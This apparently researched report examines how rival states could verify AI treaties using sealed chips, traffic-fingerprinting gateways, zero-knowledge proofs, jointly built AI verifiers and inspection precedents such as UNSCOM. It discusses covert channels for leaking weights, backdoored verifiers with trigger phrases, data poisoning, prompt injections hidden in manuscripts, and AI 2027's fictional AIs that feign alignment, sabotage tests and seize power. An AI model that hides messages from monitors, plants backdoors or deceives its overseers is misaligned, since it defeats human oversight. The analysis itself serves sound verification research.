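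All of these accounts come from organisations that took part. The trials do show that sealing a test takes little extra computing, since enclaves slow a chip by less than 5%. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both developers and data owners. The partners in the trials were companies, non-profits and institutes from friendly countries, and none of these projects has yet used the method between two governments that expect each other to cheat.

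### A gateway without a trusted processor

A sealed chip requires both sides to trust its manufacturer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from June 2026, describes a device that avoids this requirement. It is meant to catch a state that secretly does forbidden work in a declared data centre and sends out the results.

A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would fingerprint all the traffic and send the relying state only the fingerprints. Later, the relying state could choose some of them and require the inspected state to send the matching data to a verification centre. If the inspected state has falsified a fraction *p* of its records and inspectors check *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching a state that falsified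 one record in a thousand, however many records there were.

Each government would supply some of the parts and watch the parts that the other supplied. They would do this with optical splitters, simple components that divide a beam of light into two copies. A splitter on the line to the relying state would let the inspected state see everything its rival received and confirm that it was only fingerprints. Because a splitter relies on the physics of light, the states would not have to trust a chip.

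The inspected state might hide messages in the gaps between packets of data, or in the random numbers that internet connections use. Another component would send the packets on a fixed schedule and replace those numbers. The replacements must be unpredictable so that outsiders can't hijack the connections, and neither government should be able to choose them. Each government would pick a number and publish a commitment to it, and then both would reveal their numbers. They would combine the two by writing 0 wherever the digits match and 1 wherever they differ, so 0110 and 1010 would give 1100. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one government chose at random.

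The biggest remaining leak is through the model's own answers. Tiny rounding differences between chips mean that a model does not always produce the same text, and the inspected state could hide messages in these variations. Even if inspectors repeated the calculations, each *token* (a word or piece of a word) could leak about 0.1 bits. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

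Other hidden channels are far slower. A state that sent signals by faking hardware failures could leak about 1,000 bits a day. At that rate, leaking the same model would take more than 20 million years. The priority is therefore to make models give exactly the same answer every time they get the same input. The Chinese company DeepSeek released software for this in April 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed.

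So far the gateway exists only as a software simulation, though a demonstration device might cost no more than paying a small engineering team for a few months. The gateway would work only if data had no other way out of the building, such as a hidden radio or a signal sent through the power lines. Someone could still run a secret calculation inside, and if they wanted only a yes or no, even the slowest channel would be fast enough to send it out.

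### People or programs

Both governments can read an automated test before it runs and wipe the machine afterwards, which suits the inspected state. The relying state has more reason to worry, because the test finds only the tricks its designers thought of. A human examiner can follow up on something odd, but may also remember a rival's training method for life.

Harack and colleagues suggest that people could fill in while automated tests are still immature, check the machine's findings for mistakes, and take over when a test raises an alarm or the relying state disputes a result. They would be most useful for reviewing short material, such as a plan for how a state will use a model. Reading one terabyte of text at 250 words a minute would take more than 1,000 years without a break, so people would depend on the same software as the machine to check training data.

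Companies already let governments examine secret code under controlled conditions, but the results have not been entirely reassuring. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened a centre in England in 2010 where security-cleared staff examined its products for the British government. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said that it could give only limited assurance. The examiners had good access but, among other problems, could not yet confirm that the code they were reading was the code running in British networks, a check known as input verification.

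The secluded examiners that Harack and colleagues propose for the most sensitive cases would send out only one bit, a yes or no, per judgement. The inspected state would approve each piece of material before the examiners saw it. Examiners could read the most secret material early in their service and then do less sensitive work, so they would still be useful while restrictions on their travel and contact lasted. An AI model could combine some of a person's flexibility with a memory that both rivals can erase, but they would have to trust the model.

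### What a thousand bits can carry

A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits. If examiners sent 1,000 one-bit verdicts a year, smuggling the model out through them would take eight billion years. The limit is more than strict enough to stop anyone from stealing the weights this way.

Even a few yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the questions are well chosen. Ten answers can single out one possibility among 1,024, and twenty can single out one among about a million. If the relying state could set a new test each time, it could ask whether a model's training had used more than a certain number of calculations, then raise or lower the figure and ask again. After ten rounds it would know the total to within a thousandth of the range it started with. The agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone can ask them.

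A corrupt examiner could also use the verdicts as a code. Encryption keys are often 256 bits long, so if the relying state's spies had already copied the encrypted weights, 256 verdicts could give them the key to all 8 trillion bits. The examiner would have to send many false verdicts to do this, and a state that had kept the rules would notice the false accusations. The timing of true verdicts could also carry a message. An examiner who could choose which of 64 minutes to report in could send six extra bits with each verdict, so the verdicts should come out on a fixed schedule.

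Verdicts can also help a cheating state. If a forbidden model has a 10% chance of passing the test, and the state can submit ten altered versions with independent chances of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. A limit on resubmissions would protect the relying state, even though a new submission reveals nothing to it.

### Chips against governments

Chip makers designed confidential computing mainly for companies that rent computers from a cloud provider and do not want the provider to see their data. According to Trask and colleagues, the provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection. A company can often assume that they won't, but a government may be able to order them to.

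Someone with physical access to a server may be able to forge an attestation without the manufacturer's help. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors that would make such forgery possible. Intel and AMD said their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. In a neutral data centre, where each rival would have engineers close to the machines, these attacks are among the first things to plan for.

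The leading makers of sealed chips, Nvidia, Intel and AMD, are all American. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, raises a similar concern about AI testing in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong writes that Beijing sees an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Washington is not much reassured by an open pledge without outside verification.

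Dong argues that scientists from China, the United States and other countries should build the means of verification while trust is still scarce, rather than follow the common advice to rebuild trust before cooperating. Dong expects disputes about where to draw the red lines to continue, and wants checks that are continuous, independent and jointly designed. Shih and colleagues also call for research that both sides can trust. They argue that governments first need to turn broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check.

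Joint design could ease some of the worry about American chips. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival teams build and test the equipment together, as American and Soviet experts did for nuclear inspections, or develop it in public and pay prizes to anyone who finds a flaw. Chip companies would resist opening their most advanced designs to rivals or the public. Older, simpler chips would be easier to inspect but much slower.

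Alternatively, each government could supply its own machine, and both machines could run the same test. A false verdict would then go unnoticed only if both failed in the same way. This helps the relying state, but the inspected state would have to load its model into a machine its rival had built. It might accept that if the machine sat inside an information barrier, like the plutonium chamber, that let out only the agreed light.

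### Proof without a sealed machine

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours without telling him which is which. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million.

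A state could also publish a commitment to its model and then prove mathematically that this model gave certain answers, without showing anyone the weights. This would not require anyone to trust a chip. Dong correctly writes that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data, but the computation required rises steeply with the size of the calculation. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. The run itself normally takes seconds.

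At that speed, proving the answers to the 500 nerve-agent questions would take about five days, which might be acceptable. Proving a million answers a day would take more than 10,000 such machines, and today's leading models are much larger. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged the method impractical at scale and said it was unclear whether it could settle most questions about AI rules. They added that dramatic progress could make it the best approach to many of those questions. The method may be useful for a single important test well before it can cover a whole data centre.

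### When a sealed verdict is wrong

Secrecy hides an inspector's mistakes as well as a state's secrets. Suppose the agreed test program has a bug that makes it skip half of the questions. The attestation would correctly confirm that the program had run, and both governments would see "pass". Outside scientists could examine the recordings in the dispute over a possible North Korean nuclear test in 2010, but they would not have access to this evidence.

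False accusations would be just as hard to settle. If the rivals ran 1,000 tests a year and the machine wrongly reported a violation in 1% of them, there would be ten false accusations. An accused state could clear its name only by revealing the material it wanted to hide. Adding a second test, written by a different team, would help. If it had the same error rate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, both would be wrong about the same case only about once in ten years.

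Inspectors can also test the machine with cases whose answers they already know, as nuclear inspectors can check a detector with a harmless radioactive source. The rivals could mix in models that they had trained to break a rule. If a faulty machine missed half of all violations, ten such models would expose the fault more than 99.9% of the time. But nobody should build a model that breaks a ban on nerve-agent advice, so the test models would have to break a harmless substitute rule, such as a ban on explaining an invented recipe. A machine that caught those violations might still miss violations of the real rule.

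## AI verifiers audited by both sides

A *verifier AI* is an AI system that examines an inspected state's secret material and reports only an agreed verdict. Like a fixed test program, it would run in a sealed machine, but it could handle less predictable material. A fixed program can add up calculations or mark a model's answers against a list because someone has decided beforehand exactly what to look for. A verifier AI could read a 40-page research plan and judge whether the work is heading towards a banned capability, or read unfamiliar code and judge what it does.

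Some agreements would need that kind of judgement. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research that leads towards superintelligence, and no formula separates such research from ordinary computer science. Human inspectors could read the research plans, but they would remember what they read and could disclose it.

In a looser version of the idea, inspectors would use AI as an assistant. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could direct trusted outside AIs, or a company's own AI agents, to search the company's records for possible violations. People would review what the AIs flagged. This would save time but protect few secrets, and a rival would be unlikely to trust a company's own AI to report on the company.

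### A model in place of a trusted third party

Cryptographers design elaborate protocols because two parties who distrust each other can rarely find a third whom both trust. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argue that a capable AI model could sometimes be that third party. They call the arrangement a *Trusted Capable Model Environment*, and it has three conditions:

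- The parties limit what can go in and come out. For the two millionaires comparing their wealth, the model might accept two whole numbers and answer only "first" or "second".
- Information follows a fixed route through the system, and each party can check that the agreed model and instructions are running.
- The model keeps no memory between tasks.

Shumailov and colleagues also assume that the model is trustworthy and good enough at the task, which is a large assumption.

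The proposed uses involve questions that are hard to express mathematically. Two research groups could learn whether their projects overlap without describing them to each other. A regulator could ask whether a company stores customers' data dangerously, and a model would read the company's code and output yes or no. A landlord could learn whether a tenant had badly damaged a building without watching the camera recordings. A public model could also check secret parts of a program before a sealed machine runs it. This might have helped with the functions that went unchecked in Google's double-blind trial.

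They also imagine a purpose-built machine. Its users would X-ray the hardware and compare the images with the blueprints. The machine would sit in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, its memory would empty when the power went off, and it could output only a number from 1 to 10.

AI verifiers offer weaker guarantees than cryptography. A cryptographic protocol comes with a proof, usually based on a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, whereas confidence in a model comes from testing it. Better models would not fully close this gap, because ordinary language is imprecise. For example, nobody can prove that a model correctly applied "severely damaged" without first defining the term exactly.

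Shumailov and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether a network of points had been coloured with three colours so that no two linked points matched. It was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. Models have improved enormously since, but the experiment also suggested a better method. The model could more often write a correct program to check the colouring than check it directly. Where a rule can be tested exactly, as this one can, inspectors should use an ordinary program and save the verifier AI for questions that need judgement.

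*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, September 2026) describes a prototype that ran small language models in sealed hardware. In one task, a party supplied a document with some details marked secret, and others asked questions about it. When they tried to extract the secrets, unprotected models revealed them in 57% to 100% of answers. Duddu and He retrained the models to resist and added a monitor, a model from a different company that checked every answer before release. These changes cut the rate to between 1% and 3%, even counting paraphrases, and the models answered ordinary questions almost as well as before.

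Leaks in 3% of answers would be far too many for military secrets, but a verifier that could output only "clean" or "violation" would have much less room to leak. The prototype also guarded against an observer who could see which records the model opened. When the model opened only the relevant records, an observer who guessed among them was right 63% of the time. Reading every record in a fixed order cut this to 5%, but the work grows with the archive, and Duddu and He consider it impractical for more than 100,000 records. Their evidence is experimental, and everyone has to trust the chip makers.

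### Erasing its memory

The case for a verifier AI assumes that the rivals can erase its memory, that both can examine it before use, that it is competent enough for the task, and that it favours neither side.

The premise about memory is the strongest. As the security expert Schneier points out in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, a person who settles a question between two parties knows both their secrets afterwards, but the parties can delete an AI. A trained model's weights don't change as it reads, so what it has read stays in the machine's working memory unless something copies it.

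The rivals would still have to confirm that the working memory was empty and that no component had kept a copy. According to Shumailov and colleagues, Nvidia's sealed AI chips had no built-in way to guarantee this in early 2025. Operators would have to isolate the machine and turn it off and on between tasks.

If neither state trusted that, they could destroy the machine. If the verifier ran on eight chips that cost $30,000 each, shredding them after each of 100 inspections a year would cost $24 million, about a quarter of the cost of 100 human inspectors paid $1 million each.

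Forgetting also has a disadvantage for the relying state. A human inspector who read one plan in March might notice in September that another plan completes it. A cheat could split a forbidden project into ten proposals that each look harmless, and a verifier without memory would have to reread the whole archive for each new proposal to see how they fit together.

### Examining it beforehand

Schneier imagines each party taking the model into its own laboratory and testing it until satisfied. Reading the weights would not be enough, because people can't yet work out a model's reasons from them. Scher and colleagues describe the inner workings of today's models as effectively opaque to human observers. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), existing methods for interpreting a model's internals do not yet produce conclusive evidence that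 all AI experts would accept.

Testing is more informative, but only about cases like those tested. If a verifier catches all of 1,000 sample violations, its owners can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.3% of violations of that sort. They learn little from this about a flaw that someone has planted. Harack and colleagues describe a model that conceals its abilities until someone enters a password. A dishonest builder could similarly train a verifier to output "clean" whenever a file contains a certain phrase. If the phrase were five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10²⁰ possibilities, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all.

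In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of model a dishonest trainer can plant a flaw that nobody could feasibly find by examining the finished model.

Giving both sides a copy of the verifier also helps a state practise cheating. If the verifier misses one violation in ten, a state could privately rewrite a forbidden plan until its copy classified it as "clean". A limit on resubmissions would not prevent this, because the inspectors would see only the version that passed. Shumailov and colleagues raise this problem for open models in general.

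The rivals could instead keep the only finished copy of the verifier in the sealed machine. This would prevent either side from practicing privately how to deceive it, but also from examining it freely. As a compromise, they could study an early version together, then finish training it inside the machine on secret examples from both sides. Each state would know what the verifier was like before that final stage, but would have to rely on a limited number of supervised tests to learn how the final stage had changed it.

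### Whether it is competent enough

AI is already good at reading code, as Claude Mythos showed by finding old security flaws. But an inspected state could write its files to fool an AI verifier. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research manuscripts with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews. A state could try the same with a research plan. The rival states could strip out invisible text and train the verifier to ignore instructions in the material it reads, but a cleverly misleading plan would be harder to counter.

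Judging another AI model may be harder still. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. In July that year Anthropic reported that an AI agent working on the same problem succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. Current models would probably do better, but a government would hide its objective more carefully than researchers setting a puzzle. A verifier AI would therefore need access to training records as well as the finished model, which is more than many states would want to give.

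Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that a mutually trusted AI could check complex properties without revealing secrets, but that this would need favourable developments in AI technology. Models have since become much more capable, but rivals can show no comparable progress on trust.

### Whether it favours a side

A verifier could favour the country that built it. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. China could object that a rival's agency made this judgement. A model's training data can also give it a political slant that nobody intended.

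A verifier might also favour models like itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. If the verifier began as an American model, it might judge American models more leniently, even if its builders did not intend it.

Inspectors can measure this kind of bias by giving the verifier the same research plan twice, once labelled American and once Chinese, and checking whether the verdict changes. They could also compare how often the verifier misses known violations in each country's material. If it missed 10% of one country's violations and 15% of the other's, inspectors would need about 700 test violations from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These tests would not reveal a bias that appears only when a secret phrase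 is present.

### Building one together

If neither state will trust a verifier the other has built, they could build one jointly. No government has tried this, but the necessary steps are fairly clear, as are the doubts each step would leave.

The rivals would first have to agree on the AI verifier's task. The question "Does this plan aim to reduce the computing power needed to train a leading model?" may have no clear answer when the plan is for more efficient medical software. To clarify the question, the two governments could add several hundred worked examples with agreed answers, in both languages. A suspicious state would still expect its rival to look for projects that the examples don't cover.

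Next, both would review the training data. They could use only text that was in public archives before negotiations began, which would make it harder to plant anything. But in October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. For the largest model they tested, with 13 billion weights, those documents made up less than two parts in a million of the training text. The researchers didn't show that the method would work for subtler flaws or much larger models, but a state that feared a planted "clean" phrase would take the result seriously.

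Reviewers can't always recognise harmful data. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to like owls too, although the lists contained nothing about them. The effect appeared when both models had started from the same base model. The rivals should therefore be wary of training data written by either side's AI, especially if the verifier is built on a related model.

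Training would take place in a facility that both sides watched, with logs detailed enough for each to repeat it. If both states could rerun the training at home and get exactly the same weights, neither would have to trust the other's account of it. Rerunning it would confirm that the weights came from the agreed code and data, but not that the code and data were harmless. Both might also rerun the training on chips from the same company. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms control talks.

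Training the verifier might also break the agreement it was meant to enforce, because a capable one would probably take more computation than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows. The rivals would have to make an exception, settle for a weaker verifier, or start with an existing model. Starting with Google's open model Gemma would cost little, but China would then have to trust Google's original training. A very capable verifier would also be worth stealing, and if both rivals received copies, the weaker one would gain a leading model.

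Each state would test the verifier on its own cases before use. Harack and colleagues recommend that no state show its cases to anyone else, so that a dishonest builder can't train the verifier to pass them. Each state would still be unsure whether its cases resembled the violation its rival had in mind.

Once both sides were satisfied with the verifier, they would record a fingerprint of its weights, and the sealed machine would prove before each inspection that it was running the same model. This would catch a later substitution but not a flaw already there when they recorded the fingerprint. A state would still worry about physical attacks on the sealed machine.

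A state accused by an AI verifier would need a way to appeal to human reviewers. A panel from both countries could read the passage that triggered the accusation, but the verifier would have to identify that passage, which would reveal more than a one-word verdict. A state with legitimate secrets might therefore accept a false accusation rather than appeal, and its rival could not tell whether it was guilty.

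Joint training addresses the simplest form of the flaw that Goldwasser and colleagues described, in which a single dishonest party controls the training. Both states would have read the code and could choose the random numbers together, so neither could plant a flaw during the calculation without deceiving the other. The remaining risks are planted data, unnoticed mistakes, and sabotage of shared tools. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) also warns that a state could covertly insert a backdoor into a jointly developed verification tool and use it to feign compliance.

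### One verifier or two

Each state could instead build its own verifier, and both could examine the same material in sealed machines. Suppose each verifier misses 10% of violations and falsely accuses 5% of honest states, and their errors are independent. The results depend on whether one verifier's objection is enough to report a violation. The last column assumes the relying state thought there was a 20% chance of cheating before the inspection.

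| Arrangement | Violations missed | Honest states accused | Chance of cheating after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared verifier | 10% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Two verifiers, either may object | 1% | 9.75% | 0.3% |
| Two verifiers, both must object | 19% | 0.25% | 4.5% |

If either verifier can object, a violation goes undetected only when both miss it, which happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. An honest state has to satisfy both, so the chance of a false accusation is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If both must object, the chance of missing a violation rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and the chance of a false accusation falls to 5% × 5% = 0.25%. In the earlier example, where a state does very badly if it holds back alone, it should stay in the agreement only if the chance of cheating is below about 4.5%, so requiring both verifiers to object would leave it with no margin.

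Deliberate bias is a bigger problem than honest error. If a finding requires both verifiers to object, a state could build one that never objects to that state's conduct and so veto every finding against itself, as the Polish and Czechoslovak members of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission did in Korea. If one objection is enough, a state could build a verifier that always accuses its rival.

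Treating disagreement as a separate result that sends the case to people would be safer. In 1,000 cases with 200 violations, the verifiers would disagree about 36 of the violations and 76 of the honest cases. People would examine these 112 cases, and the verifiers would agree on the wrong answer in only about four others. A state could still cause delays with a verifier that disagreed constantly, but the pattern would be visible.

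These figures hold only if the verifiers make independent errors, which is unlikely. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on one another's output, so the models can have the same gaps. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

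If half of each verifier's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a training method that neither has seen described, the two together would miss 5.3% of violations even if either can object alone. That is more than five times the 1% in the table. A cheat who found the blind spot could use it every time. Joint review of training data could make this worse, since two verifiers trained on the same approved text would probably be more alike. Duddu and He used a monitor from a different company for a related reason, to avoid bias in judging the models it supervised.

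Another way to make the verifiers different is to give them different evidence. One could read research plans while the other read the chips' logs. *Chinese walls* in banks, which keep advisers and traders from sharing information, depend on people obeying the rules, but *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that an AI agent can't consult a document it has no access to, whatever its instructions or incentives. Splitting the evidence would also keep any one machine from holding all the secrets. However, neither verifier could notice a contradiction between the plans and the logs, so a third program would have to compare their findings.

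A shared verifier is simpler and holds both states to the same standard, but one hidden flaw could defeat it completely. Giving each state its own verifier makes a planted flaw less dangerous, because a state would also have to get past its rival's verifier. For two governments that expect sabotage, that protection is probably worth the extra disagreements between verifiers.

### Who checks the verifier

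The inspected state also has reason to fear the secret tests. Harack and colleagues give the example of a relying state that tests whether its rival's model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. If the model fails, the relying state learns how to hide its own equipment. Someone therefore has to check that a secret test does only what its owner has declared, which raises the recursive oversight problem again.

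Harack and colleagues offer partial remedies. People from neutral states might be allowed to see more than people from a rival state. Experts could publish a program that screens secret tests for anything suspicious. A dishonest tester could study the program and find a way around it, but this would take time and money. Several countries could also build private screening tools, compare the results, and check more closely whenever the tools disagreed.

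Inspectors could also swap parts of the test. Suppose a state declares that its 500 secret questions are all about nerve agents. The machine could replace a random half of them with public questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the results changed sharply, the declaration was probably false. This works only if the declaration is precise enough to determine which questions count as the same kind.

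The last remedy is for the tester to commit to its questions, by publishing a fingerprint of them, before the other side reveals its screening program. A tester with something to hide would then have to either risk exposure or refuse a clearly harmless check. But each screening program works only once, since the tester can study it before the next inspection. The agreement could also let states apply future checks to old tests, so a trick that worked today might be discovered years later.

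A verifier AI could do some of this screening by checking the 500 questions for any about camouflage. Its builders would then need to show that it was honest too. This chain of checks can end because each check can involve fewer secrets than the one before. A person who screens the questions learns what the chemists asked but never sees the model's weights. The rivals can stop adding machines once the remaining secret is small enough to show to people both sides accept.

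### A treaty AI designed by the rivals' AIs

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a fictional forecast with two endings, both of which include an AI that enforces a treaty between the United States and China. In the ending where the United States slows down to make its AI safer, both countries rely by mid-2028 on AIs that are smarter than any person. American diplomats warn that China's AI, DeepCent-2, is probably only pretending to share its makers' goals, and say they can prove it if they can see its weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They agree to run American-designed tests on their own computers, but have older Chinese models build and run the tests. The tests find nothing wrong, and the Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged them.

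The two AIs then make a private deal. They design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty, along with chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries gradually replace their old chips while monitors confirm each step. The governments don't have to trust each other, because a state that broke the agreement after replacing 30% of its chips would have to fight that 30% of its infrastructure as well as its rival.

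But the public treaty is a decoy. DeepCent-2 has traded away China's interests for a share of the resources in space, and in 2030 China's AI systems help to overthrow its government. In the other ending, neither country's AI shares human goals. Consensus-1 inherits distorted values from both AIs and kills almost everyone in 2030.

In both endings, the monitors correctly confirm that the new chips are running Consensus-1, but Consensus-1 has the wrong purpose. If the rivals' AIs had written a verifier's instructions, chosen its training data and designed its tests, fingerprints, logs and sealed machines could likewise confirm that the agreed verifier was running, but not that its purpose was right. The story is not evidence that this will happen, but AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a jointly built verifier would probably contain a lot of AI-written code.

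Consensus-1 also has far more power than a verifier that only reports a verdict. Scher and Thiergart discuss a milder kind of treaty AI, made by training ordinary systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Rivals could reduce the danger by giving a verifier narrow tasks, no control over other machines and no part in designing its successor.

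In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the plan, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would move their AI chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors would check that nobody had tampered with the other's monitoring equipment. The group estimates that the countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A country with a million chips would then have 15,000 untraced, in places where a verifier AI would have no data to check.

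## How inspectors are captured and what prevents it

Like the fictional Consensus-1, some real inspectors have ended up working for someone other than the parties who relied on them. No AI inspectorate exists, so the evidence on capture comes from weapons inspection, telecoms and pollution control.

### What counts as capture

An inspector is *captured* when it comes to serve one side's interests, or its own, instead of the agreed task. It may then write false reports, pass on secrets, or both.

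Honest inspectors also make mistakes, as when an instrument drifts or a tester fails to ask the question that would have revealed a dangerous ability. These mistakes usually err in both directions, while a captured inspector's apparent mistakes keep helping the same party. A bias that everyone knows about is less harmful than capture because the other side can allow for it. For example, Argentina knows which of ABACC's inspectors are Brazilian, and the agency's procedures take their nationality into account. A state that locks inspectors out, as Iran has done, obstructs them without capturing them. They can still report that they were denied access, whereas captured inspectors may report that they found no problems.

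Outsiders learn only about the cases that somebody exposes, so the record probably understates how often capture happens.

### Spies among the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts. More than 40 countries were helping by 1999, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). UNSCOM also relied on governments for clues, such as satellite photographs and defectors' tips, and by mid-1992 its teams were running out of leads, according to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992).

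The Iraqi units that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. Officials quoted in an account carried by Global Policy Forum said that inspectors tried to penetrate these units for that reason, sometimes with American help. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried radio receivers into Iraq and recorded the units' coded messages, according to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). Couriers then took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis.

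In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association, press reports in January 1999 said that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped Washington choose targets. In March The Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had also secretly rigged UNSCOM equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The equipment was installed in 1996 to handle pictures from the inspectors' cameras, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

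Accounts conflict on how much UNSCOM knew. The January reports described cooperation, but the March report said that UNSCOM neither knew of the spying nor benefited from it, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that his team had helped anyone spy. Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US* reported that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had seen evidence he considered convincing, but in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999), Annan's spokesman rejected that description of his views. The White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but insisted that all of it supported UNSCOM's work. An American official told Time that the taps had "helped us only moderately".

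It made little difference to Iraq whether UNSCOM had cooperated or its American helpers had deceived it. A rule against collecting unrelated information would not have solved the problem, because one recording could reveal both where the weapons were and how the president's guards moved. It mattered more who kept the recordings. An inspectorate that analysed its own recordings could have deleted whatever had nothing to do with weapons, but it would have needed its own codebreakers.

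UNSCOM never returned to Iraq after the bombing, and weapons inspections did not resume for almost four years. Iraq had already stopped cooperating before the strikes, so the spying was not the only cause, but it gave Iraq a good argument for keeping inspectors out.

In 1999 a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose staff were international civil servants. The UN Charter barred them from taking instructions from any government, and a small share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for their work. Their head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but refused to give them information in return. No comparable scandal followed, although UNMOVIC's inspectors spent less than four months in Iraq before the 2003 war. But relying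 on UN employees made it harder to use specialists whom only a few governments employed.

AI inspectors would face the same difficulty, because most people who understand frontier models work for companies in the rival states. The inspectors' cameras and power meters could also hide listening devices, as UNSCOM's monitoring equipment did.

### Removing the head of an agency

A government can also pressure the people who run an inspectorate. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the OPCW in 1997. In May 2000 its members renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a term ending in May 2005. In February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, asked him to resign.

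The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (July 2003) describes what followed. In March an American motion of no confidence won 17 votes in the Executive Council, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The United States then called a special session of all the members, which voted on 22 April to dismiss Bustani immediately, by 48 to 7 with 43 abstentions. The dismissal came less than eight weeks after the request.

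The United States accused Bustani of mismanaging finances, lacking transparency and damaging staff morale. Bustani told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He has also said that the United States wanted to remove him because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have led to OPCW inspections there and weakened the case for war. The tribunal did not rule on either explanation because it could decide the case without them.

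The tribunal found the dismissal unlawful because the official reason, a "lack of confidence", was extremely vague and Bustani had had no chance to defend himself before an impartial body. It reasoned that a limited term of office protects the head of an organisation only if members cannot end it whenever they like. It left open dismissal for grave misconduct after a fair hearing.

Bustani did not ask for his job back. He won 50,000 euros for the injury, 5,000 euros in costs, and his lost salary up to May 2005. The OPCW, rather than the government that had campaigned for his removal, had to pay, so the judgment did little to discourage that government from trying again.

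None of this proves that the OPCW changed any finding to please Washington, but every later head of an inspectorate could see how quickly a large contributor might end their career. In an AI inspectorate with only two main contributors, a head who accused either would take a similar risk.

### Tips the inspector cannot check

An inspectorate that depends on outside intelligence may serve the interests of those who supply it, even if all its staff are honest. Suppose two rival states have each committed ten secret violations. The state with better spies tells the inspectors about six of its rival's violations, and the rival tells them about only two. If the inspectors confirm every tip, each finding will be true, but one state will appear to have committed three times as many violations as the other.

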